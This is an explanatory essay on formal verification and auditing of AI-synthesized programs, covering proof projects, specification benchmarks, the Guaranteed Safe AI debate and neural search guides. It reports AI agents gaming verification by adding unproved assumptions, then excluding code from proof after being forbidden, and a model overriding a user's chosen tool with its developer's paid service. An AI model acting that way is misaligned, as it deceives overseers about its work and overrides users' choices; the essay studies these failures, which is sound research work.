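| SafeJIT | about 6,500 | about 485,000 | four weeks |

The human effort was far smaller. Ebner wrote about 180 prompts, and 68 of them were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" However, person-years and calendar days aren't directly comparable, especially when many agents work at once, and the theorems differ too.

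The xv6 theorem illustrates what such a proof covers. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, however its processors interleave their work. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anything will ever appear on the screen. It also doesn't rule out one program spying on another, which would matter a lot if one of the programs were an untrusted AI.

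Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to guide the agents closely, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. The agents were good at detailed proofs but bad at choosing abstractions. For example, they reasoned about the raw contents of the disk until the researchers told them to define files and directories. In one case, an agent missed a bug in a routine, then changed the code and added an unproved assumption to make the proof work.

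The SafeJIT theorem shows that the engine never crashes on any input, but not that it computes the right answers. It also depends on a model of the computer. An early version of that model included two assumptions that real computers could break: that newly written code would be immediately visible to the processor, and that memory addresses would stay below a certain limit. The original proof was valid, but only under those assumptions. Ebner found the problem within minutes by asking an agent based on a different AI model to criticise them. Once Ebner had corrected the assumptions, the proof failed at the places where the engine needed to change.

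### Whether open-ended search can keep to provable programs

An AI built from synthesized programs could require a proof that each new routine meets its specification before adding it to the library. The search would first discard candidates that fail the examples, then pass the rest to an AI prover. A correct routine would still be unavailable if the prover couldn't find a proof.

In Vero, Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent sensibly responded to this pressure by replacing an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one of its own. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, but only 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient. This is a good trade for a bank ledger, but it could seriously handicap a search that already needs a lot of computation.

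The restriction also doesn't have to be severe. Agents verified xv6, which wasn't designed for verification, by writing about 240 lines of proof per line of code. As AI makes long proofs easier to produce, fewer programs may need to be simplified.

Requiring proof of full correctness would exclude many useful programs, though. The factory scheduling policy with the unexplained weight of −1.84 works well on benchmarks, but nobody has proved that it will work well in every factory. An engineer could probably prove only that it always picks an available job. Engineers could require this weaker kind of proof for every program in an open-ended search, because it rules out certain harms without having to explain why the program works well.

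Ebner's SafeJIT proof takes another approach. It covers all the machine code the compiler could generate from any JavaScript program, including programs nobody has written yet, so Ebner didn't have to verify each piece separately. Designers of a program-built AI could similarly prove that its search can produce only programs that stay within certain limits. The search could then run without a new proof for each program.

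Another option is to prove that a container is secure and put no restrictions on the programs inside it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox to xv6 and proved that an arbitrary program inside it can't damage the kernel or change any files except those it was explicitly given. But the program can still print to the screen, including a fake prompt that looks as if it came from the system, because the theorem allows any output until the computer restarts. If an AI's job is to give people advice, this kind of proof wouldn't cover the harm that bad advice could do.

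### Proofs about neural networks

People can also prove things about a network directly. A very small network can find the larger of two numbers by computing *b* + relu(*a* − *b*), where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. Training would probably produce slightly different weights, such as

*m* = 1.001*b* + 0.998 relu(*a* − *b*).

The output is exactly right only when both numbers are 0 and in a few other cases, so the specification has to allow some error. If *a* is at least *b*, the output is 0.998*a* + 0.003*b*. Otherwise it is 1.001*b*. For numbers from 0 to 10, the error is at most 0.02.

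The proof needed two cases because the network has one relu unit. With *k* units there can be up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases. A faster method tracks only the range of each quantity. Here, relu(*a* − *b*) is between 0 and 10, so the method gives an upper bound of 10.01 + 9.98 = 19.99 on the output, while the true maximum is 10.01. The bound is too high because the method doesn't account for the fact that *b* can't be 10 when *a* − *b* is 10. In a deep network, such overestimates can accumulate until the bound is useless.

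In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. For example, a network won't report "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. Each network had 300 ReLU units, which allow up to about 10<sup>90</sup> cases, but the researchers' tool could eliminate most of them in large groups.

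For larger image classifiers, researchers usually prove that small changes to the pixels of one photograph can't change its label. They have done this for networks with millions of weights, but each photograph needs its own proof. Proofs about a network's whole behaviour have involved much smaller networks, such as Gross's taxi controllers.

Code has a clear advantage over neural networks when people can state exactly what it should do. SafeJIT's theorem covers every input to thousands of lines of code, and nothing comparable exists for a large language model. The advantage is much smaller for recognising cats, because nobody has a formal definition of what a cat looks like in a photograph. An engineer who converted a cat classifier into code could prove that it always stops and never changes a file. But an ordinary image network already has both properties, because it only does a fixed amount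 of arithmetic.

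## Writing a specification that says what was meant

Nobody can formally define a cat in a photograph, but a sorted list looks easy. Suppose someone wants a routine that takes a list *x* of whole numbers and returns them in ascending order. They write this specification for the output *y*, which has *n* items:

*y*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *y*<sub>*i*+1</sub> for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1.

This program meets it:

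```
sort(x):
    return [0, 0, 0]
```

The zeros are in ascending order, so a proof checker will accept a proof that the program meets the specification for every input. The specification requires the output to be in order, but its author forgot to require that it also contain the original numbers. The table shows wrong outputs for the list [3, 1, 3] that still pass under the most obvious repairs.

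| Requirement added to "in ascending order" | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| None | [0] |
| *y* is as long as *x* | [0, 0, 0] |
| *y* is as long as *x*, and each contains every value in the other | [1, 1, 3] |
| Every value occurs as often in *y* as in *x* | None |

With the last requirement, the only possible output is [1, 3, 3]. The specification still covers only the output, so a program that takes a century to run or sends a copy of the list to a stranger also meets it. If the items are patients sorted by age, two patients of the same age can come out in either order, which matters if the hospital wanted them in order of arrival.

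A specification is too strong if it rejects correct behaviour, and too weak if it accepts wrong behaviour. Failed proofs usually expose a postcondition that is too strong. For example, if each number in the output had to be strictly larger than the one before, no program could handle [3, 1, 3]. Proofs don't expose a postcondition that is too weak in this way, because weakening it makes the proof easier. Preconditions have the opposite effect, so making one too strong makes the proof easier. If the author adds the precondition that *x* is already in order, a program that returns *x* unchanged will pass, and the specification no longer covers the lists that people need to sort.

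Successful proofs therefore can't reveal the most dangerous mistakes in a specification. Someone has to look for them separately, for example by writing wrong programs on purpose and checking that the specification rejects them.

### How well AI writes specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can turn descriptions in ordinary language into formal specifications. It used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each problem, an agent had to write a precondition that accepted exactly the valid inputs and a postcondition that accepted exactly the correct outputs.

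Their simplest illustration is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or returns −1 if the number isn't there. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the first 20 is at position 1. There are at least four ways to get the specification wrong:

- A precondition that each number is strictly larger than the last rejects this valid list.
- A precondition that checks only the length accepts unsorted lists such as [3, 2, 3].
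- A postcondition that the output is a position containing the number rejects −1, the correct answer for 24.
- A postcondition that allows any position containing the number accepts 3 as an answer for 20.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the agents' specifications on the official contest tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models did so for 21.5–25.5%, partly because much of what they wrote didn't compile. Each agent had at most 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and stronger models have come out since.

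Many of the faulty specifications were too weak. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs. The difficulty of the problems doesn't explain all its failures. In one group of 187 problems for which it wrote a faulty specification, it could solve 153 with an ordinary Python program. When checking its own work, it approved 49 of 191 specifications that had failed a test.

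Contest problems are short and precise, unlike most requests for software. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) had AI write a formal specification and a verified fix for each of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from large Python projects. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounding box and at least one point to touch each side. Without the second condition, a box far larger than the histogram would pass.

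They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different amounts of help and counted how many issues it resolved, meaning its fix passed hidden tests. The ranges cover three verification tools.

| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| A verifier and a specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| A list of the functions to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

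Specifications that the agent wrote itself gave little or no benefit. An agent that misunderstands an issue will probably put the same misunderstanding into its specification, and its code will satisfy that specification. When Ma and colleagues had AI auditors examine specifications that the agent wrote from the issue alone, only 56% passed on average. About 4% failed because a buggy version of a function could meet them, and 42.5% failed because they left out part of the behaviour that the issue required. The agent mostly described individual functions well but didn't describe enough of them.

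The AI that wrote the correct specifications could see the official fix and the hidden tests, which nobody can see in ordinary work. Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for clues that would give away the fix, but the gain of about ten points still came from specifications whose author already knew the answer.

Tests alone are a poor substitute, though. When auditors searched for inputs on which the unaided agent's fixes behaved differently from the official ones, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Nearly a third of the fixes that passed the hidden tests behaved differently from the official fix on at least one input, although some of these differences may not matter to users.

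*VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, gave agents a Python program and asked for a Lean version, theorems about it and proofs. The main comparison used 176 reference files. Lean accepted every file from Codex and Claude Code as well formed, though it allows unfinished proofs. But the agents' theorems covered only about 10% of the content of the human-curated reference theorems, and no agent exceeded 15.6%. These figures are rough because a language model estimated the coverage, and a similar model agreed only moderately with human raters. An agent could also have scored low by choosing different theorems that were just as useful. Still, Lean's acceptance of a file is weak evidence that its theorems state anything important.

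### Two defects that survived proof

Agents proved 49,280 conditions for the security programs in *The Prover Is the Judge*, but the programs still contained defects. One was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM encodes a message by packing a few bits into each of a series of numbers. The agents' code always packed two bits, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs missed this because they covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. The smallest version passed the official tests, but the tests for the larger versions exposed the fault.

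The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely. Both computers derive their encryption keys by joining four values and applying a hash function, which scrambles them into a fixed-length result. The standard requires

HASH(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ session ID),

where ‖ means "followed by", *K* is a shared secret, *H* is a hash of the opening messages and *X* is a letter that identifies the key. The agents' code had *X* before *H*. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening handshake, which doesn't use these keys. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the faulty program would have derived the same wrong keys and understood each other perfectly.

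A formal version of each standard would have turned both defects into failed proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* therefore suggests that standards bodies publish one alongside the text. This would help a great deal wherever a standard exists, but it wouldn't cover everything that matters for security. A program can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret through its running time, so the agents tested timing separately.

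As in the xv6 project, an agent got a proof accepted by adding unproved assumptions. After the human supervisor forbade this, it excluded parts of the code from proof instead.

### Where AI-written specifications already work

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) had much better results with existing software. Its agents described 48 systems, including databases, as sets of states and possible steps, then wrote rules that every reachable state should obey. A model checker searched for violations, and the agents tried to reproduce each one in the real code. They found 249 bugs. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 of them, and developers have confirmed 68 of those.

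The agents took the rules from documentation, tests, bug reports and the history of changes, and had to cite evidence for each one. For example, under the textbook rule, a group of servers has committed a change only if most of them have saved it to disk. MongoDB can break this rule for speed by counting a change as committed once most servers hold it in memory. The agents found this in its revision history and wrote a weaker rule, which avoided the false alarms the textbook rule would have raised.

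A routine that an AI synthesizes for its own library has no such record of what people wanted. Often the only evidence of its purpose is a few examples. An AI could write a specification from the code, but it would probably describe whatever the code does, including any faults. For a routine that applies `tail` then `first`, it would write "returns the second item", even if the user wanted something else.

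People need to check only the specifications for whole tasks and for safety, not one for every routine. If the specification for a whole task is right, a false description of an inner routine can't lead to a valid proof that the task's program is correct. A safety specification, such as "never changes a file", applies to the whole library, so people need to check it only once. Both kinds are hardest to write when they concern events outside the computer.

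### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to extend proofs to those events, which Dalrymple has pursued at the British research agency ARIA. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

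A household robot might be required never to touch a person while it is moving. The world model could allow for people moving in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, the verifier can prove it safe as long as it starts braking when anyone comes within 1.5 metres plus its own stopping distance. An opaque neural network could plan the robot's actions, because the proof relies only on the braking rule. The world model doesn't have to predict where anyone will go.

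"Never harm a person" is a much harder specification because it needs formal definitions of harm and causation. A natural first attempt is to say that an action *a* harms someone if

*w*(*a*) < *w*(0),

where *w* is the person's wellbeing after the action and 0 means doing nothing. By this definition, a doctor who deliberately gives half the necessary dose does no harm if half is better than none. Whether a vaccination counts as harm depends on whether one measures *w* an hour later or a year later. Dalrymple and colleagues point to more careful theories of harm, but acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases.

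Even a perfect definition of harmful advice wouldn't be enough to stop a chatbot from giving it. Advice to take aspirin could help one reader but endanger another who has a bleeding disorder, so the world model would need detailed facts about whoever reads the answer. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this needs a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult with an opaque model. It could be easier with an AI built from synthesized programs. If its world model were legible, an auditor could look up what it predicted would happen to the reader, although Wentworth's warning about names would still apply.

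Measurable substitutes for harm are risky too. If the specification measures harm by hospital visits, an AI could keep the number low by discouraging sick people from going. A neural network could learn the concept of harm from examples instead, but then nobody could read that part of the specification.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that the proposal will not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Proofs apply to symbols, not directly to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. By that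 estimate, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary world models. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, one would have to simulate years in the life of a human body, with its 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The model would also need accurate starting data, and researchers at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain, in a map that took up 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because nobody knows in advance who will read a chatbot's answer, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

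Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being precise. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value, much as the robot's model puts an upper limit on how fast people move. To show that a virus can't infect humans, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would avoid simulating the whole body but would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

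The idea is clever but covers only one route to harm. Dickson had already pointed out that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA. The biology is also very difficult. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared what such proposals would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Defenders also say that critics attack a stronger claim than the real one. Martinez Sune replies to Dickson that the aim is a limit on the probability of failure, which needn't be zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps, it will meet the specification in reality with probability at least

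(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *ε* = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but less than 0.01% for 10,000 steps. Guarantees over short periods are therefore much easier to obtain, and the AI can stop or switch to a safe mode if nobody has renewed the proof. But someone still has to justify the value of *ε*, which no proof about the model can do. Dickson's objection applies to this estimate, although the formula makes the assumptions explicit.

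The defenders' remaining safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system while a simple backup stands by. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller is always safe. If the real world departs from the model, the backup takes over.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but not a good argument against the design, because the proof holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. A more serious limitation is that the backup has to be able to undo or contain the damage. This may be possible for a robot, which the backup can brake, but not for bad advice that someone has already read.

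Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, people should be able to build sufficiently accurate world models. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's predictions might also come from a network that nobody can audit.

Human behaviour is the hardest part to model conservatively. The robot's model works because a physical limit on running speed is enough to keep people safe. There is no equally useful limit on how people respond to words. If the model allows for every possible response to an answer, the verifier can't prove any answer safe, but if it excludes some responses, someone may respond in one of those ways. Another critic of Ammann's reply asks for a sketch of a conservative model of human psychology, since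 the proposal is meant for AIs that might be able to exploit it.

### What people can specify now

Ammann concedes much of this. The approach suits areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating, because advocates argue that guarantees are feasible for closed, well-understood systems but necessary for much more general AI.

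The table sorts some common safety properties by whether people can state them formally today.

| Property | Can people specify it? | What safety would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| A program stops and never reads outside its memory | Yes | The hardware and the model of the computer |
| Nobody can log in without the right credentials | Yes | The hardware and the secrecy of the credentials |
| A DNA synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list | Yes | The list |
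| A robot never touches a person while moving | Mostly | Its sensors and the limits on how people move |
| An electrical grid stays within safe limits | Mostly | The physical model and the range of faults it allows |
| A new DNA sequence can't harm anyone | No | Biology that nobody can yet model |
| A chatbot's advice never harms anyone | No | A definition of harm and a model of every reader |

Even when people can specify a property, they still have to trust some physical equipment. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine on the desk is the one the proof describes. To address this, Ammann proposes combining proofs with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

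The two DNA properties are easy to confuse. One of Dickson's readers complains that he attacks the general claim, when Dalrymple and colleagues had offered synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. But Dickson also quotes them making a broader claim about limiting the risk of harmful applications for any sequence. The narrower property is useful and achievable, since the synthesizer only has to compare each order with a list. But if the specification forbids only exact matches, the synthesizer can make a listed virus with one letter changed and still comply. If it also forbids close relatives, it will block some harmless research and still allow a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the list.

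## Auditing the learned component that proposes programs

An incomplete specification can fit many different programs, and the search usually returns only one. In an AI built from synthesized programs, that choice depends largely on the guide, so an auditor needs to know how much this unreadable component influences the finished code.

### Why search needs a guide

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so an unguided search soon becomes impractical in a large language. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) uses a language for ARC puzzles that has 320 rules. If any rule could follow any other, there would be about 100,000 programs with two rules and 33 million with three. Restrictions on which rules fit together reduce these numbers, but an unguided search of up to a million programs per puzzle still solved only 4 of 100. On one text-editing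 task, the unguided search tried a million programs without reaching any of size five.

DreamCoder's guide uses a task's examples to estimate how likely each library routine is to appear in the solution. These estimates determine which programs are most probable, and the search tries those first.

Suppose someone using the toy language from the first section gives the single example [4, 9, 2] → 9. At every step, Guide A assigns probability 0.4 to `sort`, 0.4 to `reverse`, 0.05 to `tail`, and 0.15 to `first`, which ends the program. Guide B is the same except that the probabilities of `sort` and `tail` are swapped.

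| Program that fits the example | Probability under guide A | Probability under guide B |
|---|---|---|
| `tail`, `first` (returns the second item) | 0.0075 | 0.06 |
| `sort`, `reverse`, `first` (returns the largest) | 0.024 | 0.003 |

The program for the largest number and the program for the second item both pass the only test available. The search stops at whichever it finds first, which is the largest-number program with guide A and the second-item program with guide B.

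Language models can also guide the search for programs. *HYSYNTH* (Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes an ARC puzzle in which each grey object has to take the colour of a single pixel next to it. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for it, all wrong, but nearly all of them used the right operations, such as `update_color`, and none used irrelevant ones like `move` or `rotate`. HySynth counts how often each operation appears in the model's attempts and gives frequent ones a lower penalty. In this puzzle, `update_color` had a penalty of 2 and the other ways of changing an object had a penalty of 4. The search tried programs in order of total penalty and found the answer after about 220,000 programs, compared with 450,000 without the guide. Over 299 tasks in three domains, HySynth solved 58%, unguided search 40% and the language models alone 2%.

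Counting operations ignores where in a program they are used. If every attempt ends by adding a full stop, that is good evidence about the last step but none about the others. Narcissus therefore scores each rule by how often the model's attempts use it in the same context. It also rewards fragments that recur across the attempts, and programs that are about the same size as the attempts. The figures for counting cover two search methods, and the figures for Narcissus are the best reported.

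| Guidance | Bit-manipulation tasks solved (of 587) | ARC puzzles solved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 302 | 4 |
| Counting operations | 57–102 | 10–12 |
| Narcissus | 350 | 40 |

On the bit-manipulation tasks, the language model's attempts were nearly all wrong, and guiding the search by counting the operations in them worked much worse than searching without a guide. The counts made it impractical to try any rule missing from the attempts. Narcissus adds a minimum score to every rule, so bad proposals can delay a solution but can't prevent the search from finding it, according to Hinnerichs and colleagues.

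Delaying a program long enough has the same effect as hiding it, though. With their settings, a rule's score is between 1 and 4. If the search draws rules in proportion to their scores, a program that needs ten rules with the minimum score could be up to about a million times less likely to be drawn than one whose ten rules all have the maximum. The search stopped after a million programs or five minutes. One of the two search methods also keeps only the best-scoring candidates at each stage, so it can discard the parts of a good program early.

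### Skalse's case for trusting the program alone

Joar Skalse argues in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023) that people can trust a program without trusting the network that wrote it, just as they already trust mathematical proofs without trusting whoever wrote them. A weak chess player, however, can't check a suggested move and has to trust whoever suggested it. Skalse proposes having the untrusted network write a legible chess program and letting that program choose the moves. People would then have to check only the program.

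His more practical example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they can't try every prompt, so they can't be very sure that it never will. If the model instead wrote an explicit set of rules for giving advice, a reviewer might be able to prove that the rules never recommend homeopathy, whatever the input.

One objection from commenters is that a network able to write a legible general AI would have to be a general AI already. Skalse accepts this, because his aim is to end up with a system people can trust, and he never claimed that they could avoid building a powerful network on the way. But people would then have the dangerous network before they had the safe program. Skalse concedes that the network would have to be reasonably aligned in practice, at least enough that people could get code from it without flaws they can't detect. He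 expects this to be easier than aligning an independent agent, since writing software is a limited task that doesn't require lasting goals. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. The agents that wrote and verified SafeJIT worked for four weeks, and agents on other projects added unproved assumptions to get their proofs accepted.

Another commenter doubts that explicit rules would work well enough, because hard tasks have many edge cases and a large set of special rules may break more often than a modest neural network trained to do the same job. Skalse has no counterexample, but he thinks the main problem with older rule-based systems was the labour they took. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years, whereas many language models working together might do a thousand years of work in a weekend. This would solve the labour problem, but it could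 easily produce more rules than anyone could read, with interactions that nobody anticipated.

Good chess programs may also be impossible to make legible. A strong program may value an odd-looking feature of a position only because positions with that feature tend to win. Skalse accepts this if people can understand the rule itself. For example, "start a maze from the end" is clear advice even if nobody can say why it works. By that standard, the factory scheduling policy would probably count as understandable, even though its weight of −1.84 is unexplained.

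Skalse has a general reply to people who think legible programs can't do the most important tasks. If someone could fully explain how a network runs a company, they could write the explanation as a program. So if no legible program can run a company, nobody will fully explain a network that does. The argument is sound if a full explanation must be detailed enough to carry out, but its consequences are limited. A legible program might exist without anyone being able to find it. And if none exists, people could still learn useful things about the network, such as whether it is lying, without understanding the rest. The chess commenter similarly argues that, for safety, people need to understand a legible program only well enough to tell that it isn't doing anything problematic.

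The same commenter offers a better argument for the proposal. Writing and explaining a new program that does an existing network's job equally well can't be harder than explaining the network, because the explained network would itself count as such a program. It may be much easier, since the writer can choose a method that is simple to explain. The argument assumes that people will then stop using the old network. A program-built AI may need its guide for as long as it runs, in which case someone still has to audit the guide.

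### Choices that the checks leave open

Skalse's analogy with proofs has a weakness. Any valid proof will do for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but two programs that pass the same checks can behave very differently. The medical rules, for example, could be proven never to recommend homeopathy and still always recommend the most expensive of several suitable drugs.

Across 14 experiments, *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) found that hundreds or thousands of programs typically matched the initial examples, even when the search covered only programs no longer than the intended one. According to *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026), systems that work from examples usually return the first match they find. The search order therefore determines which program they return.

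If a million programs pass every check and the guide determines which one comes first, its choice carries

log<sub>2</sub> 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits

of information that no check constrains. This is equivalent to 20 free yes-or-no decisions, such as what to do with an empty list or which of two equal candidates to prefer. In a library of 1,000 such routines, it would add up to 20,000 bits, or about 2,500 characters of text.

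Twenty bits is an upper limit on the guide's influence over one program. If the million programs show only 1,000 different behaviours, then only about 10 of the 20 bits affect what the program does, and the rest affect how it is written. If the specification allows only one output for each input, none of the bits affect the output, although they can still affect the running time. The figure also doesn't imply that the guide makes harmful choices, since selecting a program at random would also take 20 bits.

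Some evidence suggests that language models make these choices in a consistent direction. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven 2024 models to write code for 30 kinds of task that rely on outside services. For speech recognition, about 79% of the programs used Google's service, although at least five providers were available. With DeepSeek-V2.5, the figure was 98.6%. DeepSeek had no obvious reason to promote Google, so the preference probably came from the training data. Testing whether the code recognises speech wouldn't have revealed this preference.

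Models sometimes overrode the user's choice. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini replaced Dragonfly with a paid service from Google, Gemini's developer. These models are old, and newer ones may have different preferences, but an auditor shouldn't assume that they have none.

Some searches also discard alternatives before anyone can compare them. To save time, HySynth drops any new program that gives the same outputs as an earlier one on the example inputs. If the only example input is [4, 9, 2], a program that returns the second item and one that returns the largest number both give 9, so the search would keep only the one it built first.

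### Where the network stays in the system

How much this matters depends on what the network does after the program is finished. In Skalse's medical example, the network writes the rules once, and people can then switch it off. An auditor has one fixed program to examine and can take as long as necessary. The network's influence is limited to what it wrote in that program.

DreamCoder's guide, a neural network, proposes programs throughout learning. The solutions it helps find extend the library and make up half of its later training data. A preference in the guide can therefore affect the library, which then affects the next version of the guide. The guide learns only from tasks in one domain, so it has few sources of unrelated preferences. A language model has more, because its training text covers subjects as varied as speech recognition and politics.

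Retraining on a model's own programs might also pass on traits that aren't visible in the code. Earlier research found that a model told to love cats could pass this preference to another model through lists of numbers, even after researchers had removed everything except the numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to a model and trains only those, and disappeared when they retrained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one experiment with a preference for wolves, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

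These experiments used small models and lists of numbers, so they are weak evidence about guides that learn from programs. But they show that checking every training example for visible problems isn't always enough. Developers who retrain a guide on its own output could test for this directly by giving one copy an unusual preference and checking whether later copies inherit it.

A network can also be part of the finished program, where it handles perception or judgment. Chaudhuri describes HOUDINI, a system whose library consists of small neural networks. It searches for programs that combine these networks, trains new networks where necessary and adds them to the library for later tasks. An auditor could read how each program connects its networks but not what the networks do.

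The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit uses AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to show how much a readable search can leave unexplained. AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves, and anyone who knows the rules can follow a sequence. But it relies on a neural network to rate how promising each position is. Suppose the network rates the position after one move at 0.56 and the position after another at 0.53. A reader can confirm that AlphaGo chose the higher number, but can't learn from the search why the network rated that position higher, which is the important question.

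Kulveit adds that someone could modify AlphaGo to justify its moves by showing a few sequences that support the network's rating. These might persuade a reader, but they would be chosen to fit a rating the network had already produced. A program-built AI with a neural evaluator could produce the same kind of explanation, and the legible code around the evaluator could make that explanation more convincing than it should be.

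### What an auditor can do

The most direct option is to add checks so that fewer programs pass. The system can look for an input on which two passing programs disagree and ask a person for the right answer, a method that *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) calls interactive disambiguation. The list [7, 1, 5, 3] tells the two toy programs apart, because one returns 1 and the other returns 7. *Programming Not Only by Example* also found that carefully selected examples distinguish programs quickly.

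In the best case, each question rules out half of the remaining programs, and 20 questions reduce a million programs to one. If each question rules out only 1% of them, it takes about 1,375 questions. Rare faults are the hardest to remove this way, because nearly every program gives the right answer on nearly every input. The person also has to know the right answer to each question, and they may not know it for the tasks where people most want help from AI.

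Chaudhuri describes a method that could help an auditor decide where to look. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, runs its candidate programs on extra inputs and groups the programs that behave alike. If the passing programs fall into several groups, the specification probably leaves some behavior undefined. But a neural network generates AlphaCode's extra inputs, so an auditor would want some from another source.

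Using several guides is another way to find such gaps, because a person can examine any differences in how the resulting programs behave. Using two guides roughly doubles the computation needed for the search, and the comparison fails when the guides share a bias. If each of two guides makes the same bad choice in 1% of tasks, both will make it in 0.01% of tasks if their errors are independent, but in up to 1% if they aren't. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested came from six companies, yet they still tended to choose Google for speech recognition.

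An auditor could also require the system to return the simplest program that passes, regardless of how the guide ranks it. If a fixed rule broke ties, the guide would not affect which program was returned. But the system would have to rule out every simpler program, which is the work the guide is meant to avoid. That search might be feasible for the HySynth puzzle, where an unguided search took four and a half minutes, but it would be impossible for DreamCoder's sorting program written in the starting operations.

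A preference for short, simple programs can also select one the user didn't intend, as *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems* (2023) warns. In the toy example, `tail` then `first` is shorter than the program that returns the largest number. Simplicity also depends on the library, because a long program becomes short once the library has a routine for most of it. The guide therefore affects which programs count as simple if it influenced the library.

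A compromise that takes less computation is to collect several passing programs and choose one at random. If the search finds 16 of the million passing programs, the guide can no longer determine the exact result, but it still narrows the million to 16, a choice of about 16 bits. If all 16 are minor variations on the same program, choosing at random makes almost no difference.

Developers can instead make the neural part smaller. HySynth and Narcissus consult the language model only before the search starts, then convert its attempts into scores that a person can inspect. An auditor could see that HySynth gives `update_color` a score of 2 and ask whether that is reasonable. The scores show what the guide favours but not why, and simplifying them can reduce performance, as the results for counting operations show.

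The same approach can shrink a network inside a program. The chess commenter suggests having language models write perhaps 1,000 short functions that detect features of a position, such as whether three pawns protect the king. A neural network would then combine the features, and it could presumably be smaller than one that recognises them itself. Nobody in the discussion knows how much smaller it could be without playing worse, and the auditor would also have to check the 1,000 or so functions.

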